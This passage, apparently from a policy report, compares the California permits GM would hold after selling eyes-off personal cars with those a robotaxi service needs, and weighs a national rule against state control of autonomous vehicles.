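Some press coverage of Anderson's claim suggested that selling personal cars would earn GM the approvals a robotaxi service needs. In California, that is partly true of the DMV's approval and not true of the CPUC's:

| What GM would have after selling eyes-off cars | What it would still need for a robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Certification to federal safety standards | Nothing more, if the car's design still complies |
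| A Level 3 deployment permit for highways | Amendments for driverless driving, city streets, and new areas or models |
| A safety case and test miles | An updated case and at least 25,000 more miles |
| Proof that it can pay claims | Commercial insurance for the ride service |
| No permission to charge fares | A carrier permit and the CPUC's approval of driverless service |

Permission for its cars to run errands without a driver would help GM much more than permission for eyes-off driving. With it, GM would already have a driverless permit, remote staff and emergency procedures, and most of the remaining requirements would concern the taxi business. If a partner such as Uber already held the carrier permit, GM might never need its own.

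Regulators would, however, learn less from private cars than from taxis. For privately owned cars in non-commercial use, California lets manufacturers leave out the date, time and place when they report that a car got stuck. Leaving these out protects owners' privacy, but it would make it harder for GM to show that its cars can handle the streets where a taxi service would operate.

Using one permit for both businesses is also risky because a serious taxi crash could lead the DMV to switch off a feature that thousands of owners had paid for. The 2026 rules reduce that risk by letting the DMV limit the areas, speeds, weather conditions or fleet size a permit allows instead of suspending it.

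### One national rule or local control

The industry's case for a national rule is stronger for personal cars than for taxis, because a robotaxi can stay in one city, while an owner may want to drive to Nevada and her car might have to hand back control at the state line. GM says state rules will affect where owners can use eyes-off driving, according to EconoTimes. Meeting fifty sets of rules also costs money without necessarily making the software safer.

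Supporters add that delay leads to more deaths. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Waymo's injury record partly supports the argument about delay, but Congress would be wrong to assume that every other maker's system is as safe. Lawsuits also compensate people injured by faulty systems.

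States and safety groups want to keep local control because local officials often see problems that national crash figures miss. San Francisco took its concerns about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). State regulators can also act quickly. California barred Waymo from freeways within a week of Waymo cars entering a closed road.

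Local control can also protect interests other than safety, such as existing drivers' jobs. Voters may reasonably care about those jobs, but a limit on fleet size doesn't set a standard for how safely the cars must drive. Even in California, the state holds most of the power, and a court upheld the CPUC's decision to let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

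Congress could set one standard for how the cars must drive and leave states the power to restrict a service that causes trouble. That would spare GM much of the work of getting eyes-off driving approved state by state. GM or its partner would still need permission wherever it wanted to run a taxi service.
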